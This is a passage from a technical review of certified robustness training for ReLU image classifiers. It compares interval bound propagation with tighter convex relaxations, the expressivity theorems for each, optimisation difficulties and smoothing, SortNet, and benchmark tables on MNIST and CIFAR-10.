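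### The difficulty of constructing them

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions used in practice. They call an activation squashable if it never decreases and levels off in both directions, or if a small network of units with that activation can compute a function that does. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Their construction also grows exponentially with the size of the domain.

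Wang and colleagues then asked whether an efficient construction is possible. Suppose a network has inputs and an output between 0 and 1, and the task is to find its smallest and largest outputs to within δ. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both is good enough. For any smaller δ, they prove that the problem is strictly harder than NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. An efficient way to turn any network into an equivalent one with nearly exact interval bounds would solve this problem efficiently, because IBP runs quickly on the new network. Under that assumption, no such method exists, even for a network that is already robust.

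The result concerns the worst case over all networks and requires good bounds on every box, whereas a certified classifier needs good bounds only on small boxes around images and can compute a different function elsewhere. The result is also about the time needed to find a suitable network. It does not by itself show that the network must be large, so it supports the optimisation explanation at least as much as the capacity one.

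### Three points that interval analysis cannot fully separate

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a limit in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that applies to networks of any size. Suppose a network with one input must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so an ideal classifier is robust at every radius below 1. Its output must then be zero at −1 and 1, where the sign changes.

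Their main theorem implies that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include this output. Here, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include zero. IBP therefore cannot prove robustness at every radius below 1, however large the network is. If no interval proof is required, one hidden layer is enough to classify any such set of points robustly at every radius up to the midpoints.

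Two small networks show how much this limit matters. The first is 1 − |x|, written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the box [−r, r], IBP bounds the network as if both ReLUs could equal r at once. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so IBP proves only radii below 0.5 around the middle point. The second is 1 − ReLU(10x − 9) − ReLU(−10x − 9), which equals 1 for |x| ≤ 0.9 and falls steeply beyond that. IBP proves every radius below 0.95 around the middle point and every radius below 1 around the other two. Steeper slopes can raise the 0.95 limit arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot make it reach 1.

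The theorem by Mirman and colleagues excludes only a proof that works for every radius up to the midpoint between two classes, so they overstate the result when they present it as an explanation of the gap between certified and standard accuracy. Benchmarks fix one radius in advance. If the boxes of that radius around differently labelled images do not touch, the 2019 theorem guarantees that some network exists that IBP can certify on all of those images.

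A second theorem sets a stricter limit for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels of −1 and 1, and networks whose output at each point equals its label. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 (rounded up) points. Nine points are enough for IBP to fail at a radius of 0.5, and 25 at a radius of 0.1. With one hidden layer, a ReLU that switches on stays on for all points further in the same direction. The slopes needed for each change of label therefore accumulate towards the ends of the row, where IBP adds up their absolute values. Deeper networks can clip these contributions, so the theorem does not apply to CNN7.

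### Which piecewise-linear functions each relaxation can express

IBP is the loosest common relaxation, so a tighter one might let networks represent more functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared the common relaxations in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise-linear functions, which are made of flat pieces joined at their edges. A relaxation can express such a function precisely if some finite ReLU network computes it and the relaxation gives that network's exact output range on every input box.

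The comparison includes CROWN with the same lower line, either y = 0 or y = z, for every unstable neuron. It also includes the triangle relaxation, which combines CROWN's upper line with both lower lines and is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. Multi-neuron relaxations describe the joint behaviour of several neurons in a layer. For functions of one input, "yes" in the table means that the relaxation can express every function of that kind.

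| Functions of one input | IBP | CROWN, fixed lower line | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All piecewise-linear | no | open | open | yes |

IBP can express every monotone function because a network can build one from steps that all rise or all fall. Rising steps all have their lowest values at the left end of an interval and their highest at the right end, so IBP's assumption that they reach their extremes together is correct.

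The absolute value is convex but not monotone, and IBP does not bound it exactly. On [−1, 1], the true range of |x| is [0, 1], but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives IBP bounds of [0, 2]. CROWN's upper lines for the two ReLUs, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. With lower lines of zero, CROWN therefore gives the exact bounds [0, 1].

A tighter relaxation can also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. A one-layer network can compute a convex function by adding one ReLU for each bend, and each ReLU can face left or right. The triangle relaxation is exact for every choice of directions, so a function with ten bends has 1,024 suitable networks. With CROWN's lower line fixed at zero, only one network of this general form has exact bounds. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could give the same architecture more usable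 functions, if the optimisation problems can be overcome. This suggestion is closer to a claim about effective capacity than the existence theorems are, but they did not test it by training networks.

### The maximum of two inputs

With two or more inputs, the advantage of the triangle relaxation over IBP is no longer enough. A single ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

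On the unit square, the true maximum of this function is 1. IBP puts y in [0, 1] and x − y in [−1, 1], so the ReLU's output lies in [0, 1] and the sum has an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with its upper line, (x − y + 1)/2. The sum is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. The ReLU is zero there, but its upper line gives 0.5.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network can express max(x, y) precisely under the triangle relaxation, and therefore under any single-neuron relaxation. A finite network has only finitely many linear pieces, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. There, they can replace the whole network with a single-ReLU network without loosening its bounds. The replacement has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are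 not exact.

This is surprising because the maximum is convex and monotone, and finding its exact range on a box only requires evaluating it at two corners. But the theorem requires exact bounds on every box. With one more ReLU, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) computes the maximum on the unit square, and even IBP gives its exact range there, [0, 1]. On the smaller square where both inputs are at most 0.5, IBP gives this network an upper bound of 1 instead of 0.5.

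### Relaxations that treat several neurons together

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations remove this barrier for the maximum of two inputs, computed as ReLU(x − y) + y. On the unit square, a relaxation that relates the ReLU's output to both x − y and y can include the constraint that the output is at most 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. The same reasoning gives exact bounds on every smaller box inside the square, which no single-neuron relaxation can achieve with any finite network. The paper extends the unit-square result to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by nesting the calculation.

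They also prove that, for any piecewise-linear function and input region, some network represents the function and lets a multi-neuron relaxation compute its range on that region exactly. They contrast this with the impossibility theorem for single-neuron relaxations, but the two results use different standards. Their proof fixes one input region and adds ReLUs that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum there. Clipping also makes IBP exact on one fixed region, as the extra ReLU in the previous example shows. The general theorem therefore does not show that multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage over IBP, although the unclipped maximum does.

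For networks without such additions, even very powerful relaxations can give loose bounds. In one example, the first layer and its ReLUs can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable points is 1. A convex relaxation that works layer by layer must include (1, 1), where the sum is 0, so its lower bound is too low by at least 1. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Mao, Zhang and Vechev extend this result to relaxations that cover any fixed fraction below 1 of a network's layers at once. They propose training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave practical algorithms to future work.

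### Why the theorems do not measure the loss in CNN7

The positive and negative theorems are compatible because the positive one allows a small error in the bounds, while the negative one concerns exact bounds. For any error above zero, some ReLU network approximates max(x, y) with IBP bounds within that error of the true range on every box in the unit square. No finite network reduces the error to zero on all of these boxes, and the required size may grow without limit as the error shrinks. A classifier rarely needs exact bounds, because a lower bound of 0.01 on the margin certifies a prediction just as well as a lower bound of 1.

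CNN7 has a fixed number of layers and neurons, and its convolutions use the same weights across the whole image. The existence theorem allows networks far larger than this, while the impossibility theorems apply to a standard of exactness that certification does not require. Measuring the lost capacity would require knowing the highest certified accuracy CNN7 could reach with any weights. Training results give only a lower limit on that accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues raised some of those results by tuning alone.

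Preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues give one hint that exact representation may not be the main obstacle in practice. Their theorems do not extend to activations that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value, for which a single unit has exact interval bounds. But replacing ReLUs with such activations in the experiments made networks no easier to train or certify.

### Neurons with built-in bounds

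Another approach changes the neuron so that simple bounds are tight from the start. An ℓ∞-distance neuron with weights w and bias b outputs

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest absolute difference between any input and its weight, plus the bias. Changing every input by at most ε changes this output by at most ε. The same holds after any number of layers, so each logit changes by at most ε and the margin between two logits by at most 2ε. A prediction is therefore certified whenever its margin is above 2ε, and a single forward pass is enough to check this.

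One such neuron can compute max(x, y) on the unit square, a function that no ReLU network expresses precisely under the triangle relaxation. With both weights and the bias set to −1, the neuron outputs max(x + 1, y + 1) − 1, which equals max(x, y). Its interval bounds are exact on every box in the square.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses Boolean functions to explain why these neurons work better than earlier designs with built-in bounds. The earlier networks kept ordinary affine layers but required the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights to add up to at most 1. Suppose such a neuron has to compute the logical OR of d binary inputs. At least one of its weights is no larger than 1/d, so turning on that input alone hardly changes the output.

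They prove that depth does not remove this weakness. For every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no such network has a certified radius above 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this limit is 0.005, while a nearest-neighbor classifier achieves 0.5 for any d. These networks also cannot approximate max(x, y) on the unit square with an error below 0.25, whatever their size and activation function. By contrast, two layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons can represent any Boolean function exactly, because each neuron can act as a logical OR.

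These impossibility results do not apply to IBP-trained ReLU networks, which have no such weight limit. In the IBP-trained network that Müller and colleagues measured, the average weight sum exceeded 1 in every layer except the first. Even the formula y + ReLU(x − y) has weights that add up to 2.

### SortNet and the difficulty of training it

An earlier alternative, MaxMin, replaces the activation function with a step that sorts neurons in pairs. It can represent all the necessary functions, but only with many layers. A MaxMin network needs at least 13 layers to find the largest of 3,072 inputs, and earlier experiments used no more than four because deeper networks were hard to train. Sorting larger groups would reduce the number of layers needed, but it takes more computation and makes optimisation harder.

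SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues developed, combines the two designs. Each neuron adds its own bias to every input, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the output still changes by no more than ε. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

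To avoid sorting during training, they set the weight of the i-th largest value to (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. With ρ = 0.5, the values 3, 2 and 1 give 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 = 2.125. Training can estimate this sum by randomly setting each value to zero with probability ρ and taking the largest that remains. The largest value survives with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest becomes the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), so the average equals the weighted sum.

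The random step also addresses a weakness of ℓ∞-distance neurons. For a given image, only the input furthest from its weight affects a neuron's output, so only one of perhaps 5,120 weights receives a gradient. In SortNet, the random zeros sometimes remove that input and let another weight learn. SortNet certified more images than ℓ∞-distance networks on every dataset and radius tested, but according to the SortNet paper, a follow-up study had already improved ℓ∞-distance networks significantly. Part of those networks' original shortfall was therefore probably due to training.

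The table compares SortNet's certified accuracy, in per cent, with that of IBP-trained CNN7 networks from CTBENCH. The last row gives the highest figure for each setting among the 2025 and 2026 ReLU results quoted earlier.

| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 98.14 | 93.40 | 56.94 | 40.39 |
| CNN7, plain IBP | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 |
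| Best ReLU result | 98.53 | 93.95 | 65.08 | 35.84 |

In 2022, SortNet had the highest certified accuracy in all four settings among methods that could be certified in reasonable time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggested that designing networks like it might work better than computing bounds for ordinary networks. SortNet now leads only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, it is 8.1 points behind, and on MNIST even well-tuned plain IBP is slightly more accurate.

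SortNet's lead at 8/255 suggests that the data are not the limit, but it does not show that ReLU networks cannot represent a better classifier, because the networks being compared also differ in size and type. SortNet's CIFAR-10 model has six fully connected layers with about 120 million trainable biases, whereas CNN7's largest layer has about 17 million weights.

The result at 2/255 is harder to explain by limits on representation. With enough neurons, ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet can approximate any function whose output changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. These include robust classifiers for any dataset whose differently labelled images are far enough apart. SortNet still certifies fewer images than ReLU networks, so the shortfall must come from its finite size, its training or how well it generalises.

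## The view that optimisation, not lost capacity, is the obstacle

Training with tighter bounds has often given worse results than training with loose interval bounds, even though tighter bounds should restrict the network less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) argues that tight relaxations produce a loss that is hard to minimise by gradient descent. On this view, good weights still exist for the architecture, but training fails to find them.

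### The paradox of tighter relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best certified accuracy an architecture can reach under a strictly tighter relaxation is at least as high as under a looser one. Here, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image the looser one does, for any network. It therefore certifies at least as many images when applied to the weights that are best for the looser relaxation, and other weights may do better still. With a perfect optimiser, switching to the tighter relaxation could therefore never lower certified accuracy.

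They compared IBP with four tighter relaxations. One, hBox, uses IBP's constant bounds for unstable neurons but treats active neurons exactly, so that their contributions can cancel. DeepZ, the relaxation in Wong and colleagues' method, uses CROWN's upper line and a parallel lower line through the origin. In this comparison, CROWN-IBP keeps its linear bounds throughout training instead of switching to intervals.

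The tightness score in the table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for one normally trained MNIST network. The other columns show the certified accuracy, in per cent, of small convolutional networks, each trained and certified with the same relaxation. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN photographs of house numbers.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
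|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP does best in every column, but all these radii are large. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same convolutional network reaches 94.6% with IBP, 94.5% with CROWN and 94.9% with DeepZ. A fully connected network reaches 89.5% with IBP and 92.5% with DeepZ. Any explanation of the paradox therefore has to account for why it appears mainly at large radii.

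IBP also benefited from the choice of random seed in one case. On the fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.3, its 74.0% was the best result from ten seeds, which averaged 70.7%. CROWN-IBP reached 70.5% with a single seed.

### Jumps in the loss

A relaxation is continuous if a small enough change to the weights always makes only a small change to the bounds. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ are continuous and show that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP are not.

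In one of their examples, an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(x + w), and the output is their difference, so the true output is always 0. While w is between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, and hBox gives the same lower bound as IBP, −(1 + w). At w = 1 the neurons become active, hBox cancels them against each other, and its bound jumps from −2 to 0. The IBP bound stays at −2.

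Suppose training starts at w = 0.9 and aims to raise this lower bound. The gradient points towards smaller w, because the bound rises steadily in that direction until it reaches 0 at w = −1, where both neurons are inactive. The bound is also 0 at w = 1, only 0.1 away, where both neurons are active, but the gradient at w = 0.9 points away from that solution. Training with hBox would switch these neurons off just as IBP does.

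To test the effect of continuity separately, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. One version widens every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω at each end. The other versions widen it by an amount that varies between 0 and ω and jumps at regular steps, which makes them tighter but discontinuous. With ω = 2, the constant version certified 73.4% of images on average. One jump per unit gave 78.3%, 100 jumps gave 68.0%, and 1,000 jumps gave a trivial 11.3%. With few jumps, the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from discontinuity, but with very many, training failed. These artificial jumps may not resemble those of CROWN, so the experiment does not show how much of CROWN's deficit comes from discontinuity.

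### Sensitivity to small weight changes

Even a continuous loss can be hard to minimise if it bends a lot as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. They define the relaxation's sensitivity as the highest degree these polynomials can have.

IBP and hBox have a sensitivity of 1, so their bounds consist of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN, the sensitivity is at most 2 × 3ᴮ × Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the limit is 60,000. This is a worst case, and an actual loss may be far simpler.

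A single neuron with input x + b, where x is between −1 and 1, illustrates the difference. For b between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable, and narrowing its IBP interval requires lowering b. The vertical gap between DeepZ's two lines is (1 − b²)/2, which is largest at b = 0 and is zero at b = −1 and b = 1. Training that narrows this gap lowers b if it starts below zero and raises b if it starts above. DeepZ can therefore leave the neuron active, but it also gives gradient descent two minima instead of one. In a large network, many such choices can combine into many minima of different quality.

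Jovanović and colleagues attribute DeepZ's poor results to sensitivity, because DeepZ is continuous, and hBox's to discontinuity. They infer this by elimination from five relaxations. They also modified relaxations to improve one property at a time, but this often made another property worse, and no modified relaxation beat IBP.

### Better weights that training missed

More direct evidence comes from certifying a network with a different relaxation from the one used to train it. On the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, hBox certifies 86.8% of images after IBP training but 83.7% after hBox training. On the fully connected network, the figures are 74.0% and 57.0%. On the convolutional network, the percentage of images that CROWN certifies is about four points higher after DeepZ training than after CROWN training.

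In each case, the same architecture has weights that perform better under a relaxation than the weights that training with that relaxation found. But the comparison uses certified accuracy on test images, while training minimises a loss on training images, so some of the difference could come from poorer generalisation.

The same experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that exact interval bounds cause the shortfall. At ε = 0.3, IBP certifies none of the test images on the convolutional network trained with CROWN and 0.4% on the one trained with DeepZ, so neither network has the tight interval bounds that IBP training produces. Yet their natural accuracies, 92.6% and 92.5%, are lower than the 95.9% reached after IBP training. Lost capacity could explain this only if linear relaxations impose harmful restrictions of their own, as Zhang and colleagues conjectured in 2019.

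### Smoothness and the perturbation radius

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured how much the loss and its gradient change from step to step during training on CIFAR-10. Early in the warm-up, while the radius was small, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP gave a lower loss than IBP. But their gradients were less stable, and the advantage had disappeared by the time the radius reached 8/255.

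In their theory, a linear relaxation bounds an output by g·x + b, where the slope g depends on the weights. The largest value of this bound over a perturbation box of radius ε is g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b. They derive an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one step, and one term in that limit is proportional to both ε and the rate at which g changes with the weights. Under IBP, g is zero, so this term vanishes. For other relaxations it grows with ε, which may be why they fall behind IBP at large radii. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a continuity that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack.

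Lee and colleagues also designed a relaxation to be tight and smooth. It follows CROWN-IBP but chooses the slope of each lower line with one gradient step, which sets many slopes to zero. The table gives natural / certified accuracy in per cent for the same small CIFAR-10 architecture.

| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.02 / 44.61 | 67.52 / 49.85 | 71.20 / 51.50 | 68.51 / 50.58 |
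| 4/255 | 53.58 / 37.20 | 54.44 / 35.53 | 59.22 / 38.12 | 57.47 / 38.48 |
| 8/255 | 44.29 / 29.05 | 38.63 / 24.63 | 43.23 / 26.98 | 43.99 / 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 32.90 / 21.74 | 23.35 / 15.58 | 24.89 / 17.93 | 34.07 / 22.13 |

At 8/255, the smoother relaxation certifies 5.7 points more than CROWN-IBP, so CROWN-IBP's deficit at that radius was largely avoidable. The smoother relaxation certifies only 1.3 points more than IBP, and its natural accuracy is slightly lower than IBP's. At 2/255, all three tighter methods, including the two that Lee and colleagues found hard to optimise, beat IBP by at least five points on both natural and certified accuracy.

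Lee and colleagues add that training with a tight but uneven loss may settle on weights suited only to the small radii used during warm-up. They suggest this may shrink the weights too much and reduce the network's capacity. If so, poor optimisation would lead to lost capacity, and the two explanations would be compatible.

### Averaging the loss over perturbed weights

If an uneven loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should make tight relaxations work. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

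L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)], where each entry of e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

They prove that the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable if L does not grow too fast, and argue that averaging makes local minima shallower.

One of their examples is CROWN's lower bound on ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The bound is 1 when w is zero or negative and w when w is positive, because CROWN changes its lower line at w = 0. Gradient descent on this bound from w = 0.5 lowers w, and the bound falls towards 0 until a step crosses w = 0. The bound then jumps to 1, and descent stops because the slope there is zero.

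Averaging with σ = 0.1 turns the jump into a steep slope. The averaged bound has a minimum of about 0.22 near w = 0.17. At w = 0 its slope is about −3.5, so descent moves back towards the minimum.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient by sampling. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) does this without derivatives of the loss. It evaluates the loss at θ + e and θ − e and sums e × [L(θ + e) − L(θ − e)] over many draws of e. In the example, at w = 0 with e = 0.1, the two bounds are 0.1 and 1, so the product is −0.09, which has the correct sign.

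Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) instead averages the ordinary gradients at the perturbed weights. The gradients at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 are 1 and 0, and their average of 0.5 has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the gradient of the averaged loss when the original loss has jumps. Any benefit from RGS must therefore come mostly from something other than detecting jumps, such as averaging out the effects of sensitivity.

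The choice of σ also matters. In plots of the loss around one small network, σ = 0.00005 appeared to remove a bad local minimum and σ = 0.0005 appeared to flatten nearly everything. Yet PGPE training worked best with σ between 0.001 and 0.01. The plots follow a single direction in weight space and seem to be a poor guide to training.

### Tight relaxations with a smoothed loss

Balauca and colleagues first trained CNN3, a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights, using PGPE. They certified all networks with the same complete verifier, so a mismatch between training and certification cannot explain the differences. The table gives natural / certified accuracy in per cent.

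| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.02 / 91.23 | 95.95 / 90.04 | 94.52 / 87.02 | 97.44 / 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.02 / 77.23 | 85.70 / 66.69 | 89.16 / 74.00 | 91.05 / 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.05 / 37.69 | 47.70 / 36.72 | 44.55 / 34.09 | 54.17 / 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.63 / 25.72 | 33.06 / 22.97 | 30.48 / 21.75 | 31.37 / 22.19 |

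CROWN beats IBP in every setting when both are trained with PGPE, partly because PGPE makes IBP worse. Compared with IBP trained with ordinary gradients, CROWN with PGPE certifies 0.3 and 1.3 points more at the small radii but 3.0 and 3.5 points less at the large ones. Also, only the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same training settings as ordinary gradients. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy on CNN3 from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered IBP's from 91.23% to 90.46%, so noise in the weights does not help every loss. On a version of CNN3 with 1,100 weights, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 68.47% to 82.66%. Because the architecture and the relaxation stayed the same, this is the best evidence that optimisation had been limiting the tight relaxation.

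The next table gives results for CNN5, a five-layer network with 166,000 to 1.2 million weights, depending on the dataset.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.94 / 95.82 | 54.92 / 45.36 | 19.55 / 13.92 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 96.25 | 67.03 / 53.81 | 26.92 / 18.07 |
| CROWN, ordinary gradient | 98.50 / 95.95 | 65.43 / 53.16 | not reported |
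| CROWN, RGS | 98.97 / 97.15 | 67.88 / 54.91 | 27.84 / 19.73 |

CROWN with RGS has the best results in each column. On CIFAR-10, however, RGS accounts for little of its lead over IBP. CROWN with ordinary gradients already leads IBP by 10.5 points in natural accuracy and 7.8 points in certified accuracy, and RGS adds 2.5 and 1.8 points respectively. On MNIST, almost all the gain in certified accuracy comes from RGS.

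Smoothing was not enough for CROWN to match IBP at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 40.10% natural and 25.25% certified accuracy with CROWN and RGS, compared with 41.05% and 29.12% with IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the CROWN results to 41.66% and 29.25%, barely above those of IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need stronger regularisation than CROWN provides to be certifiable at large radii. But the CROWN network trained from scratch has an adversarial accuracy of only 25.93%, so difficulty in certifying it can account for at most 0.7 points of its 3.9-point deficit in certified accuracy, and most of the deficit is a real lack of robustness.

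A test on CNN7 would take too much compute. Training one CNN3 on MNIST with PGPE took 304 GPU-hours, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. RGS only doubles the compute needed for ordinary training, but computing CROWN bounds for CNN7 already took too much. The largest CIFAR-10 network in these experiments, a wider CNN5 with 1.25 million weights, reached 72.64% natural and 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255. This beats plain IBP but not MTL-IBP on CNN7, which has 17.2 million weights. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues still judged interval bounds to be the most effective approximation for training.

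### Unstable neurons and the geometry of the data

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, studied how the shortfall depends on the data. They compared adversarial and certified training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using both the usual per-coordinate perturbations and ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

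| Training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 62.2 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepZ | 57.3 | 39.1 | 22.5 | 55.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 50.2 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 22.0 |
| IBP | 47.4 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| IBP with Shi and colleagues' changes | 52.4 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 15.1 |

DeepZ, the tightest relaxation tested, was the best certified method at a perturbation size of 2/255 and the worst at 8/255. Under ℓ2 perturbations it led by more than 23 points. The paradox therefore depends on the kind of perturbation as well as its size.

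On TinyImageNet, certified training trailed adversarial training by up to 35 points in natural accuracy and 20 points in adversarial accuracy. But on MNIST under ℓ∞ perturbations, Shi and colleagues' version of IBP was more robust than adversarial training, with 89.6% adversarial accuracy compared with 67.9% at ε = 0.4.

To vary the data directly, De Bartolomeis and colleagues generated points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with one class on each sphere. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 500 points, using either adversarial training or DeepZ. Three changes widened the gap between the methods:

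- A larger ℓ2 radius steadily increased it in both natural and adversarial accuracy.
- A smaller margin, meaning less distance between the spheres, widened it to as much as 30 points in natural and 35 points in adversarial accuracy.
- Allowing perturbations along more random directions, at a fixed radius, widened it to as much as 25 and 45 points. With more directions available, one of them is more likely to point towards the other class.

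In the experiment on directions, the spheres were 20 apart and the radius was 5, so the perturbed classes could not overlap and a perfectly robust classifier existed. Adversarial training came much closer to this classifier with the same architecture.

All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons summed over training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues reason that a harder boundary needs more linear pieces, which places more neurons' switching points near the data. Relaxations are loose at unstable neurons, so the relaxed region may cross the class boundary even when the true region does not, in which case the loss penalises a correct classifier.

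They acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed, so the evidence is a correlation. The correlation also fits more than one mechanism, because unstable neurons cause the looseness that De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe and are also where CROWN's jumps and DeepZ's curvature arise. It can reverse at the end of training, since the most accurate certified CIFAR-10 networks in CTBENCH had the most unstable neurons.

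### The reply from the capacity view

The higher accuracy that comes with smoothing is consistent with both the optimisation view and the capacity view. A tighter relaxation penalises active neurons and opposing weights less than IBP does, and it can represent more functions exactly. If smoothing makes it possible to train with such a relaxation, the network also escapes some of IBP's restrictions.

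The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 partly support this reply. Most of CNN5's accuracy gain over IBP came from using CROWN without smoothing, even though CROWN's loss is less favourable. The wider CNN5 also beat a CNN7 that was trained with IBP and had about fourteen times as many weights, so IBP used the larger network poorly. The reply is weaker at large radii, where CROWN and DeepZ networks do worse than IBP networks despite being free of IBP's restrictions.

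To help distinguish between the accounts, one could compare the CROWN loss on the training set for CNN5 weights trained with ordinary CROWN, CROWN with RGS and IBP. If ordinary CROWN training ended with a higher loss than either of the others, the optimiser must have missed weights with a lower loss. If the losses were equal and only test accuracy differed, the benefit of smoothing would be better generalisation.

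Measuring neuron utilisation and propagation tightness in smoothed networks would test the capacity account. If RGS raised the accuracy of CROWN networks while both measures stayed the same, inactive neurons and sign restrictions could not easily explain the gain. If utilisation rose and interval bounds became looser as accuracy improved, recovered capacity would remain a plausible cause. No such measurements appear to have been published. Balauca and colleagues plot training losses only for different settings of PGPE, so their plots don't compare smoothed training with ordinary training.

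## Whether weaker bound pressure in training restores accuracy

If training on interval bounds reduces a network's effective capacity, a loss that relies on them less should restore some accuracy. The most accurate certified-training methods for ReLU networks all relax the IBP loss in some way. They combine bounds with adversarial attacks during training, then use a complete verifier to prove robustness afterwards.

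### Losses between PGD and IBP

For one image, let a be the margins between the correct class and each other class at the point an attack finds, and let b be IBP's lower bounds on those margins over the full box. With L(m) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), PGD training minimises L(a) and IBP training minimises L(b). Six methods use losses between these two.

| Method | Training loss | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
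| COLT | L(c) | c: lowest margins an attack finds inside a DeepZ region of hidden values |
| IBP-R | L(a) + wA | A: area of the ReLU relaxations; w: its weight |
| SABR | L(b′) | b′: IBP bounds over a box of radius λε near the attack point |
| TAPS | L(d) | d: lowest margins attacks find inside the IBP box of a hidden layer |
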